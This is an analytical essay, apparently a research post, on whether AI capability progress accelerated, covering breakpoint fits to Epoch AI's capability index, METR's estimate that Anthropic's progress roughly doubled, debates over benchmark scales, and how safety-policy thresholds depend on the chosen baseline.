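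The candidate models should include smooth curves, because if progress speeds up gradually, a bent line will fit the data better than a straight one even though nothing special happened at t₀. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they look for a single bend, while a real acceleration might be more continuous.

### How soon a speed-up would show

Ho and colleagues simulated a speed-up to test how quickly such a method would detect it. Their simulated models improve by about 0.55 units a year until the pace suddenly doubles, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a bent line to the frontier, and counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it passed a threshold.

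With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold when noise increased from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. Larger accelerations were barely easier to detect.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. Suppose the pace really doubles in 20 of 100 periods and the method detects all 20. It would also flag about 30 of the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

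On real data, the same method found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of about 1.95 is just under the researchers' threshold of 2. Judging by the simulations, noise alone could produce a false alarm fairly often. The simulations don't cover distortions in the scale, because a single capability number determines how well each simulated model does.

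### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a longer analysis published in December 2025, covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on the ECI. The best-fitting line with one bend through those 17 models bends on 8 April 2024. It rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% speed-up.

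The bent line had a lower AIC than the straight one (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). When Epoch AI resampled the frontier 2,000 times, the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The evidence for some change is therefore fairly good, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

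The size of the speed-up depends heavily on when the series starts. To extend the series back before 2023, Epoch AI included models with as few as three benchmark scores. The next table uses the scores from that analysis but measures the earlier pace more simply, from one starting model to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo came out the day after the estimated break. From then to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the frontier rose by 16.6 points a year.

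| Starting model | Points a year until April 2024 | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.4 | 12 |

Progress speeds up from every starting point, but the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 12. The lowest ratio relies on Gopher, an early DeepMind model whose 90% interval runs from 82 to 110. The highest relies on GPT-4, which led the index for almost a year. Epoch AI says that leaving out the data from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. On this simple measure, progress still speeds up without those data, but the size of the speedup changes substantially.

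The same method gives a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, with the break in October 2024. Epoch AI left comparing the bent line with a smooth curve for later work.

### Eight curves and four metrics

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with a more demanding study. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizons, from version 1.1 of the task suite
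- a mathematics index, fitted to individual questions from several maths benchmarks
- an index built in a similar way from WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems

For each metric, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, with t in years since the first observation:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible jump and a new pace |
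| Piecewise line | One bend, if BIC favours it | A sudden change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at date t₀ |

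Epoch AI allowed the smooth curves to bend only upward, so only the split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown.

Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead. The first round for the ECI used data up to June 2024, and each later round added one observation. Epoch AI then checked whether dropping a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve came first. Any curve that came first in at least 5% of these checks counted as one of the best.

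Choosing which models represent the frontier can affect the result, and so can the frequency of releases. If developers release more models in later years, an ordinary fit gives those years more weight. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a new record when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
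- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records
- daily values on straight lines drawn from each record to the next

The main conclusions were the same for all four versions. The two daily versions stop busy months from counting for more than quiet ones, but luck still affects the records. Suppose all models are equally good and their scores have a standard error of 2 points. The best of five will score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 3.7. Going from five releases to 20 would then raise the frontier by 1.4 points without any better models. This bias is small compared with 15 points a year, but it favours finding an acceleration.

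There was strong evidence of a speed-up in the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning split, which fits separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models, predicted best across all three. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each metric, so it remains unclear how the pace was changing.

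These three results overlap. The ECI also includes the benchmarks in the mathematics index, and all three metrics lean towards programming and mathematics.

### Why WeirdML might differ

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test doesn't reward what developers had been training for. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a much more restricted setting than recent reinforcement learning has focused on.

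WeirdML may also have too little data to show a change, since only about a year of its results come from before reasoning models. If six frontier models were spread evenly over that year and scattered around their trend by 3 points, the standard error of the fitted slope would be about 3.6 points a year. The speed-up on the ECI was about 7 points a year, so one of the same size could easily be missed on WeirdML. The result is therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that the speed-up wasn't universal.

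### Was it reasoning models?

The newer ECI data seem at first to confirm that reasoning models contributed to the speed-up. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier for reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning frontier between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

But the slower figure, 6.4 points a year for non-reasoning models, depends on GPT-4. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. Refitting the trend without GPT-4 gives 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the faster trend to the slower one falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

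GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Even if the true score were 120.8, the non-reasoning frontier would have risen by less than 6 points in the first year, about half its gain in the second. So progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too, before or around the time that reasoning models arrived. The difference between 14 points and 6 is therefore partly due to slow progress in 2023.

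In the December study, the bend falls on 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The shape of the fitted line may explain part of this gap, because a bent line has to be continuous and so can't represent a jump. On the September 2026 data, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and is steeper by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines meet 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A continuous fit would therefore tend to put the bend too early, even if the real change came in September.

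Epoch AI uses "reasoning" loosely. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer questions, using more reinforcement learning, and training models to reason step by step. The trend alone doesn't show the separate effect of each change.

### The rival explanation

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that a change in the mix of tests may have caused the bend in the trend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which especially suit reasoning models. This shift can make an index rise faster even if no skill is improving faster. When Lewis examined the ECI, he also found that the newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones.

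Lewis thinks METR's task suite has a similar join. Its shortest tasks come from SWAA (software atomic actions), a set of single steps that take people seconds. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a set of longer software tasks. He says that the SWAA tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and that the graph of models' scores over time bends upward at about the same point.

If longer tasks consist of many short steps that all have to succeed, they should separate models more sharply. Suppose a model's chance of completing a single step rises from 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.75 log-odds units. Its chance of completing all 20 steps of a task, if the steps are independent, rises from 12% to 36%, a gain of 1.4 units. Steady improvement on single steps would then look nearly twice as fast once longer tasks replaced short ones in the benchmarks.

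If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizons both sped up because they moved from less sensitive tests to more sensitive ones at about the time reasoning models arrived, so they don't confirm each other.

As supporting evidence, Lewis notes that WeirdML shows no acceleration. It is a single test with a fairly shallow slope, so it has no such join. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30 to 40% lower than the others, and the index seems to bend less than the ECI, although Lewis admits he may be seeing what he wants to see. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) provides another clue, since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell once all its short tasks counted as passed. Lewis attributes this to fitting a single curve to two sets of tasks with different slopes, which forces a compromise between them.

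Lewis doesn't claim to have proved this, since the index may have corrected properly for the steeper slopes. He chose 2024 as the dividing line without testing other dates, and looked up missing benchmark release dates himself. He also didn't refit the ECI on older or newer benchmarks alone, because he expected the remaining data to be so sparse and noisy that the bend might disappear even if it were real.

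The timing also doesn't quite fit the METR explanation. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so the tasks near its limit were much longer than SWAA tasks more than a year before the trend in the horizons bent. This doesn't rule out a distortion, because short tasks can still affect later models' horizons, as Opus 4.6 shows.

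When METR revised its suite, it added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and the doubling times became shorter. But the doubling time since 2023 was still about 1.5 times as long as the one since 2024 (1.52 on the old suite and 1.48 on the new one). The relative speed-up therefore hardly depended on how many longer tasks the suite contained. This is evidence against Lewis, but it is weak because the two periods overlap and both suites contain the same join.

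Developers could also have produced a false speed-up by optimising their models for well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing recent benchmarks that AI companies report results on with recent ones that they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies report, equal to about two months of progress at the pace after April 2024. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so this explanation has little support.

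The simpler explanation is that developers found a better way to train models and the models improved faster. This fits the results on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from about 2% to about 25% at the end of 2024, a jump that is visible without a statistical model. But FrontierMath is a reasoning test, so both explanations can be partly right: models may have improved much faster at reasoning, while indices that increasingly tested reasoning exaggerated the change in their overall ability.

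### A break in progress or a kink in the scale

A short calculation shows which objections could explain the bend away. Suppose that the frontier is at level y₀ when a sharp break occurs, and that its slope is s₁ just before and s₂ just after. Now convert the scores with any smooth, rising function f. By the chain rule, the new slopes are f′(y₀)s₁ and f′(y₀)s₂, and their ratio is

f′(y₀)s₂ / f′(y₀)s₁ = s₂ / s₁

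Changing the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sudden change in pace by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For example, suppose the time horizon is 10 minutes when its doubling time suddenly falls from seven months to four. The pace rises from about 1.7 to 3 doublings a year on a logarithmic scale, and from about 12 to 21 minutes a year on a linear scale. The ratio is 1.75 on both scales.

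A sharp break is much better evidence that progress sped up than a gradual acceleration is. It doesn't matter whether one ECI point always represents the same amount of capability, as long as that amount doesn't change abruptly at the level where the break occurs.

But the argument applies only to the slopes immediately before and after the break. Analysts estimate the slopes over several years, and a smoothly bent scale can make steady progress appear to speed up gradually over that time. If the measured pace grows by a constant percentage each month, the ratio of the average slope in the second half of the period to that in the first half is the square root of the total growth factor. A ratio of 1.85 would require the pace to grow by a factor of 1.85², or about 3.4, over the whole period. That would be a strong distortion, but a milder one could account for part of the speed-up.

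In the April 2026 study, several smooth curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split. The data therefore don't show that the break was sharp, and if it wasn't, a change of scale could change the ratio.

Lewis's explanation is different because it involves a kink in the scale itself. Suppose that one unit of real improvement adds k₁ points to the index below y₀ and k₂ points above it. Then

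measured ratio = (k₂ / k₁) × (s₂ / s₁)

If k₂ / k₁ were 1.85, steady progress would produce the entire bend Epoch AI found. The next table shows how the real ratio would change if the index failed to correct for steeper benchmarks. Lewis's slope ratio was 1.5 with the ECI's usual penalty on steep slopes and about 2 without it.

| Assumed error in the index | k₂ / k₁ | Real speed-up if the measured ratio is 1.85 |
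|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.85 |
| The penalty shrinks a true slope ratio of 2 to 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.4 |
| The index misses a true slope ratio of 1.5 completely | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The index misses a true slope ratio of 2 completely | 2 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are extreme, because the ECI estimates each benchmark's slope in order to make this correction. The second row is more plausible, although a few badly measured slopes could have inflated the ratio of 2. If that row is right, the real speed-up was about 40%, less than half of the reported 90%.

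### What would settle it

Models that reach a given score later than the frontier did can help distinguish a kink in the scale, which occurs at a particular score, from a real speed-up, which occurs at a particular time. If the scale has a kink near an ECI of 130, which the frontier reached in June 2024, a group of weaker models should also appear to speed up when it passes 130, even if it does so a year later.

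Google's Gemma models with about 30 billion parameters show how this would work. In the September 2026 scores, Gemma 2 (June 2024) has 122.4, Gemma 3 (March 2025) has 130.8, and Gemma 4 (April 2026) has 142.4. The pace was 11.8 points a year up to Gemma 3 and 10.9 after it, so there is no sign of a kink at 130. But three scores with margins of error of several points are weak evidence. A more reliable comparison would need to include many model families and account for when each one adopted reasoning.

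A more direct test for METR's horizons is to fit the trend using only the HCAST tasks for all models since 2023. If the 2024 bend remains, joining them with the SWAA tasks can't have caused it. Giving each set of tasks its own slope would be a useful second check because it keeps all the data.

To check whether new tests caused the bend in the ECI, researchers would have to run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed set of benchmarks, old and new, so that the mix of tests no longer changes with time. They could estimate the benchmarks' slopes from non-reasoning models alone, so that reasoning models' particular strengths don't affect the slopes, and then apply those slopes to all frontier models. Developers have withdrawn some of the older models, but open-weight ones such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are still available. If the bend also appeared on the older benchmarks, the arrival of new tests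 couldn't explain it. If it appeared only on the reasoning benchmarks, the speed-up would be real but limited to the skills those benchmarks test.

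## Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Some AI companies' safety policies set thresholds as multiples of an earlier pace of progress, so a second speed-up in 2026 would have practical consequences. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold in its July 2026 policy only if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Automated research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

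### Twice as fast as what?

Other companies have used different multiples and baselines. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its highest threshold for AI research at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gives the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace. Anterola and colleagues propose that all three companies use the same procedure: measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it.

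The choice of baseline can affect whether a company has crossed a threshold. The ECI frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. If a company now gained 25 points a year, its pace would be three times the earlier rate, 1.6 times the later rate, and slightly more than twice the average of the two.

Anthropic's wording specifies the fastest sustained rate, which makes the threshold harder to cross. People could still disagree about how long a pace must last to count as sustained, and about when AI began to contribute much. Comparing each year with the year before would avoid these questions, but it could miss a gradual acceleration. For example, a pace that grew by 40% every year would almost double every two years, but a year-to-year comparison would never show a doubling.

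Small differences in estimates matter near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described the research speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold, although it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

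### METR's two estimates

The main evidence for a new speed-up comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what Anthropic published about its Claude Mythos Preview model in spring 2026, describes several weaknesses in the index. Most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. Reasonable selections of benchmarks can emphasise or hide the model's strengths. Few models and tests link Anthropic's internal data to the public data, so errors in those results can stretch or shrink the newest part of the scale.

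METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores in the main analysis have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

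METR also made the broader judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period. This judgement draws on interviews and internal evidence as well as the AECI, so it is not simply the 1.9 figure rounded up. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa adds that most but not all of the team agreed with the judgement.

Both estimates are for well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than open-ended work. News reports often left out this limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

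### What moves the figure of 1.9

Under other reasonable methods, METR's estimate from the AECI ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa attributes this range to the assumed distribution of task difficulty and reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. If so, this is the rescaling problem described in the first section. For the ratio to fall from 1.9 to 1.1, a point gained after October 2025 would have to represent, on average, 58% as much progress as a point gained before then.

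METR's slopes are averages over 19 months and 12 months, so even a gradual bend in the scale can change their ratio a lot. The 95% interval covers only errors in the models' scores, not this uncertainty.

The choice of models matters too:

| Models included | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, before METR added the newest internal ones | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
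| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the figure of 1.7 comes from an earlier Anthropic document. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may overstate their earlier progress and 1.4 could be too low.

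The baseline is uncertain even for Anthropic alone, because the company's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If a more typical earlier pace was 18, the ratio falls to 1.6. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the trend line it fitted to its earlier frontier models rose by 13.6 points a year, which would put the ratio at 2.1. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic may have revised the index in between. Even so, changing the baseline by a few points a year can move Anthropic's ratio from one side of a threshold of 2 to the other.

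### Public and unreleased models

A company's released models may not show how fast it is progressing. If every model reaches the public two months after Anthropic's staff start using it, the public trend has the same slope as the internal one but lags it by two months. A growing delay also flattens the public trend. For example, if the delay grows from one month to three over a year in which the internal frontier gains 30 points, the public sees only ten months of that progress, or 25 points.

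Using different dates for different models can cause the opposite error. Suppose an analyst dates old models by their public release and new ones by their first internal use, two months before release. If scores rise 15 points a year, the new models will appear 2.5 points above the trend even if progress hasn't sped up. METR had the dates when unreleased models became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put those models on the same timeline as the released ones.

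Internal models can be well ahead of public ones. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) noted in December that Anthropic had reported an AECI of 186.3 for an internal model, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The 6.9-point gap is about twelve weeks of progress at 29 points a year. A commenter extrapolated the pace between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to mid-November and got 185, so the internal model was roughly in line with Anthropic's recent progress. Its score was not evidence that the faster pace had ended with METR's visit.

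### A jump or a steeper slope?

Much of the disagreement about 2026 concerns Mythos Preview. Anthropic placed it 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through its earlier models, or about five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about 1 point above the same line. These scores could mean that Anthropic's progress sped up, or that a larger model produced a one-off gain.

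Soon after Mythos Preview came out, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, another article from the time, gave a higher figure in its title. Todd thought it was too early to call this an acceleration, because Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors or might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was much larger.

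Later models help distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what happens to a company that used to gain 15 points a year. In the middle row, the jump comes halfway through the first year.

| What changes | Gain in first year | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump of 6 points | 21 | 15 |
| A jump of 6 points, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25.7 | 24.5 |
| A slope 1.9 times as steep from the start, with no jump | 28.5 | 28.5 |

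All three cases look like a speed-up in the first year, but a company that had only a one-time jump is back to its old pace in the second.

Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways and came to a similar conclusion. A jump at Mythos matched the data well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 if the slope changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use the model.

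The figure of 1.63 is lower than METR's 1.9 because the jump accounts for part of the rise. The 1.63 figure also depends on which model families are in the fit. Opus was Anthropic's largest model family for most of the period, followed by the larger Mythos family. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 for Mythos, possibly because Anthropic was using Mythos to train Opus, which let the smaller models catch up. The Opus trend can't stay this steep for long without overtaking Mythos, so it would overstate the pace at the frontier.

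These re-plots use few data points with large errors, and dprkay chose the date of the slope change after seeing the graph. The re-plots cast more doubt on a doubling of the pace than on a speed-up. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the earlier pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the earlier pace only recently.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't fully check METR's broader judgement because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

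Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose that material had been redacted and to share its highest-level conclusions. The redacted evidence might not have settled the question anyway, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

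### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's two judgements into a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 from AI alone. This agrees with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. If Anthropic's threshold requires AI by itself to double the pace, this speed-up falls short. Cotra reads the threshold as requiring that the total pace double and that AI be a plausible cause, which METR's estimates would satisfy.

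Cotra also works out how much more productive AI would have to make researchers in order to double the overall pace. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Discovering better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the required speed-up:

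required increase in labour = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9

Because new ideas get harder to find, Cotra thinks the increase now needs to be around tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The two numbers are close, but the calculation assumes that AI doubled the pace, so their agreement shows only that the explanation is consistent.

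People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. According to Todd, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos in spring, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated a 1.6-fold gain. If staff overestimated by the same factor in October, the real gain was about fivefold, which is still within Cotra's range of 4 to 9 but well below ten.

Anthropic's view of what caused the bend in its index seems to have changed. In spring it attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

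### A late arrival at Anthropic

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), explains the trend break at Anthropic differently. He argues that, on the public ECI, the 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI, and Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

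This would help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes every developer. Suppose the leading company has been gaining 14 points a year since its own speed-up. A rival then doubles its pace from 8 to 16 points a year and eventually takes the lead. The pace at the frontier rises by only about 14%, from 14 to 16 points a year.

Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI had been growing about three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even without a change in either company's usual growth rate.

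Late adoption of reasoning training and AI-assisted research would both make Anthropic's scores rise faster, so the continuing rise doesn't show which explanation is right. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI might help, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted them. If AI assistance is the main cause, other companies with similar tools should also be speeding up.

### Signs from other companies

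Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's public index. As of September, Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, and the frontier for reasoning models was rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would have reached about 168 by mid-November, so Fable 5.2 is about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend.

Scores rose by roughly 26 points a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, but this estimate is very uncertain. If each score had an independent 90% margin of 3.3 points, like Fable 5's in September, the pace could be from about 16 to 37 points a year. Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method in 2026, so part of the gain may come from the revised index. If later models confirm the gain, nostalgebraist's explanation will look weaker, because the frontier as a whole will have sped up twice.

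Points on the AECI and the public ECI aren't interchangeable. Todd heard that Anthropic had given the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, while Epoch AI gives 130 to the original version. If GPT-5 is fixed at 150 on both indexes, Fable 5.2 is 29.4 points above GPT-5 on the AECI but only 24 on the ECI, which would make an AECI point worth about 0.8 ECI points. Dividing Anthropic's 29 AECI points a year by the public frontier's 14 ECI points a year therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is moving twice as fast. METR's ratio of 1.9 isn't affected.

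The comparison group can matter as much as the index. Todd reported that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index but well above trend on Anthropic's (the AECI), and suggested that the two indexes weighted skills differently. A commenter replied that both results came from Anthropic's data. The estimate on Epoch AI's scale was converted from the AECI score so that people could compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic had been behind the rest of the industry, the same score could be far above Anthropic's earlier trend and close to the industry's.

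Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up the company's own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

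The contrast with Anthropic may be real. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, whereas Google named more computing power as a cause of its best result. But Google's index may use different tests and a different scale from the AECI, which could hide a gradual speed-up. The two companies' reports therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to their models.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data on its own research count against METR's conclusion, though the comparison is less direct. Researchers at OpenAI were using far more AI and producing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If AI had almost doubled the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect clearer signs of it at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind.

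But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. A shortage of computing power can limit how many experiments researchers run, while AI helps them choose better ones. Naam's comparison of internal time horizons also suggests slow growth at OpenAI, but the changing mix of tasks could explain the apparent slowness. Neither result shows whether OpenAI's models improved faster in 2026.

METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, about 3.6 months, doesn't settle the matter either. A better test would apply METR's analysis of Anthropic to OpenAI and Google, with the same benchmarks, the same baseline period and the same rule for dating unreleased models. Any remaining differences would be much more likely to reflect the companies themselves.

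## Is there a scale on which the pace of AI progress is a fact?

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress became 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable methods lower that figure to 1.1 or raise it to 2.9, mainly because they space the scale differently. More data would settle the matter only if one of these scales were the right one, and Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that none of them is.

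### Lewis's argument

The argument's premise is that claims about speed need an interval scale. An interval scale is enough for "twice as fast" because that claim compares two differences. Claims that a model is ten times better, or that capability grows exponentially, need a ratio scale, which is an interval scale with a true zero. For example, 200 kelvins is twice as hot as 100 kelvins, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C because the Celsius zero is arbitrary.

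The next premise is that no available measure gives an interval scale of capability. For a benchmark to measure capability, its score has to reflect the skill it tests, and that skill has to correspond to what people mean by capability. Even if these links are loose, a model with a higher score is probably better. But to tell how much better, both links have to be almost exact. Sprinting has links this close, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Faster footballers also tend to be better, but equal gains in running speed don't correspond to equal gains in football ability.

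Equal gains in score can also differ in value, and the most valuable gains may come at either end of the scale. An autopilot that is nearly always right may still be useless, so removing the last few errors matters most. With an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes may matter most. A benchmark with no floor or ceiling could therefore still distort the distances between scores. Lewis also refers readers to Lizka Vaintrob for this criticism.

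If both premises hold, a claim that the pace of progress has doubled partly reflects the speaker's choice of scale. Lewis thinks some scales are better than others. He says that capability is surely closer to linear in ECI points than in the 250th power of ECI points. People can also rank some distances. Most would agree, for example, that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Such judgements give what he calls an ordered metric scale. They rule out absurd rescalings, but they are too coarse to distinguish a speed-up of 1.1 from one of 1.9.

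### Exact distances or broad coverage

The psychologist Joel Michell made the underlying criticism of his own field. As Lewis summarises it, psychologists build the assumption that mental traits are quantities into their statistical models. Makers of classical IQ tests, for example, rank people by their total scores and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test-makers defined it that way.

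The Rasch model comes closest to answering Michell. It is the one-parameter item response model, in which every question has the same slope:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Equal slopes make gaps in ability directly comparable. Suppose model B does as well on a hard question as model A does on an easy one, and model D does as well on the same hard question as model C does on the same easy one. Both gaps in ability equal the difference in difficulty between the two questions, so B is as far above A as D is above C.

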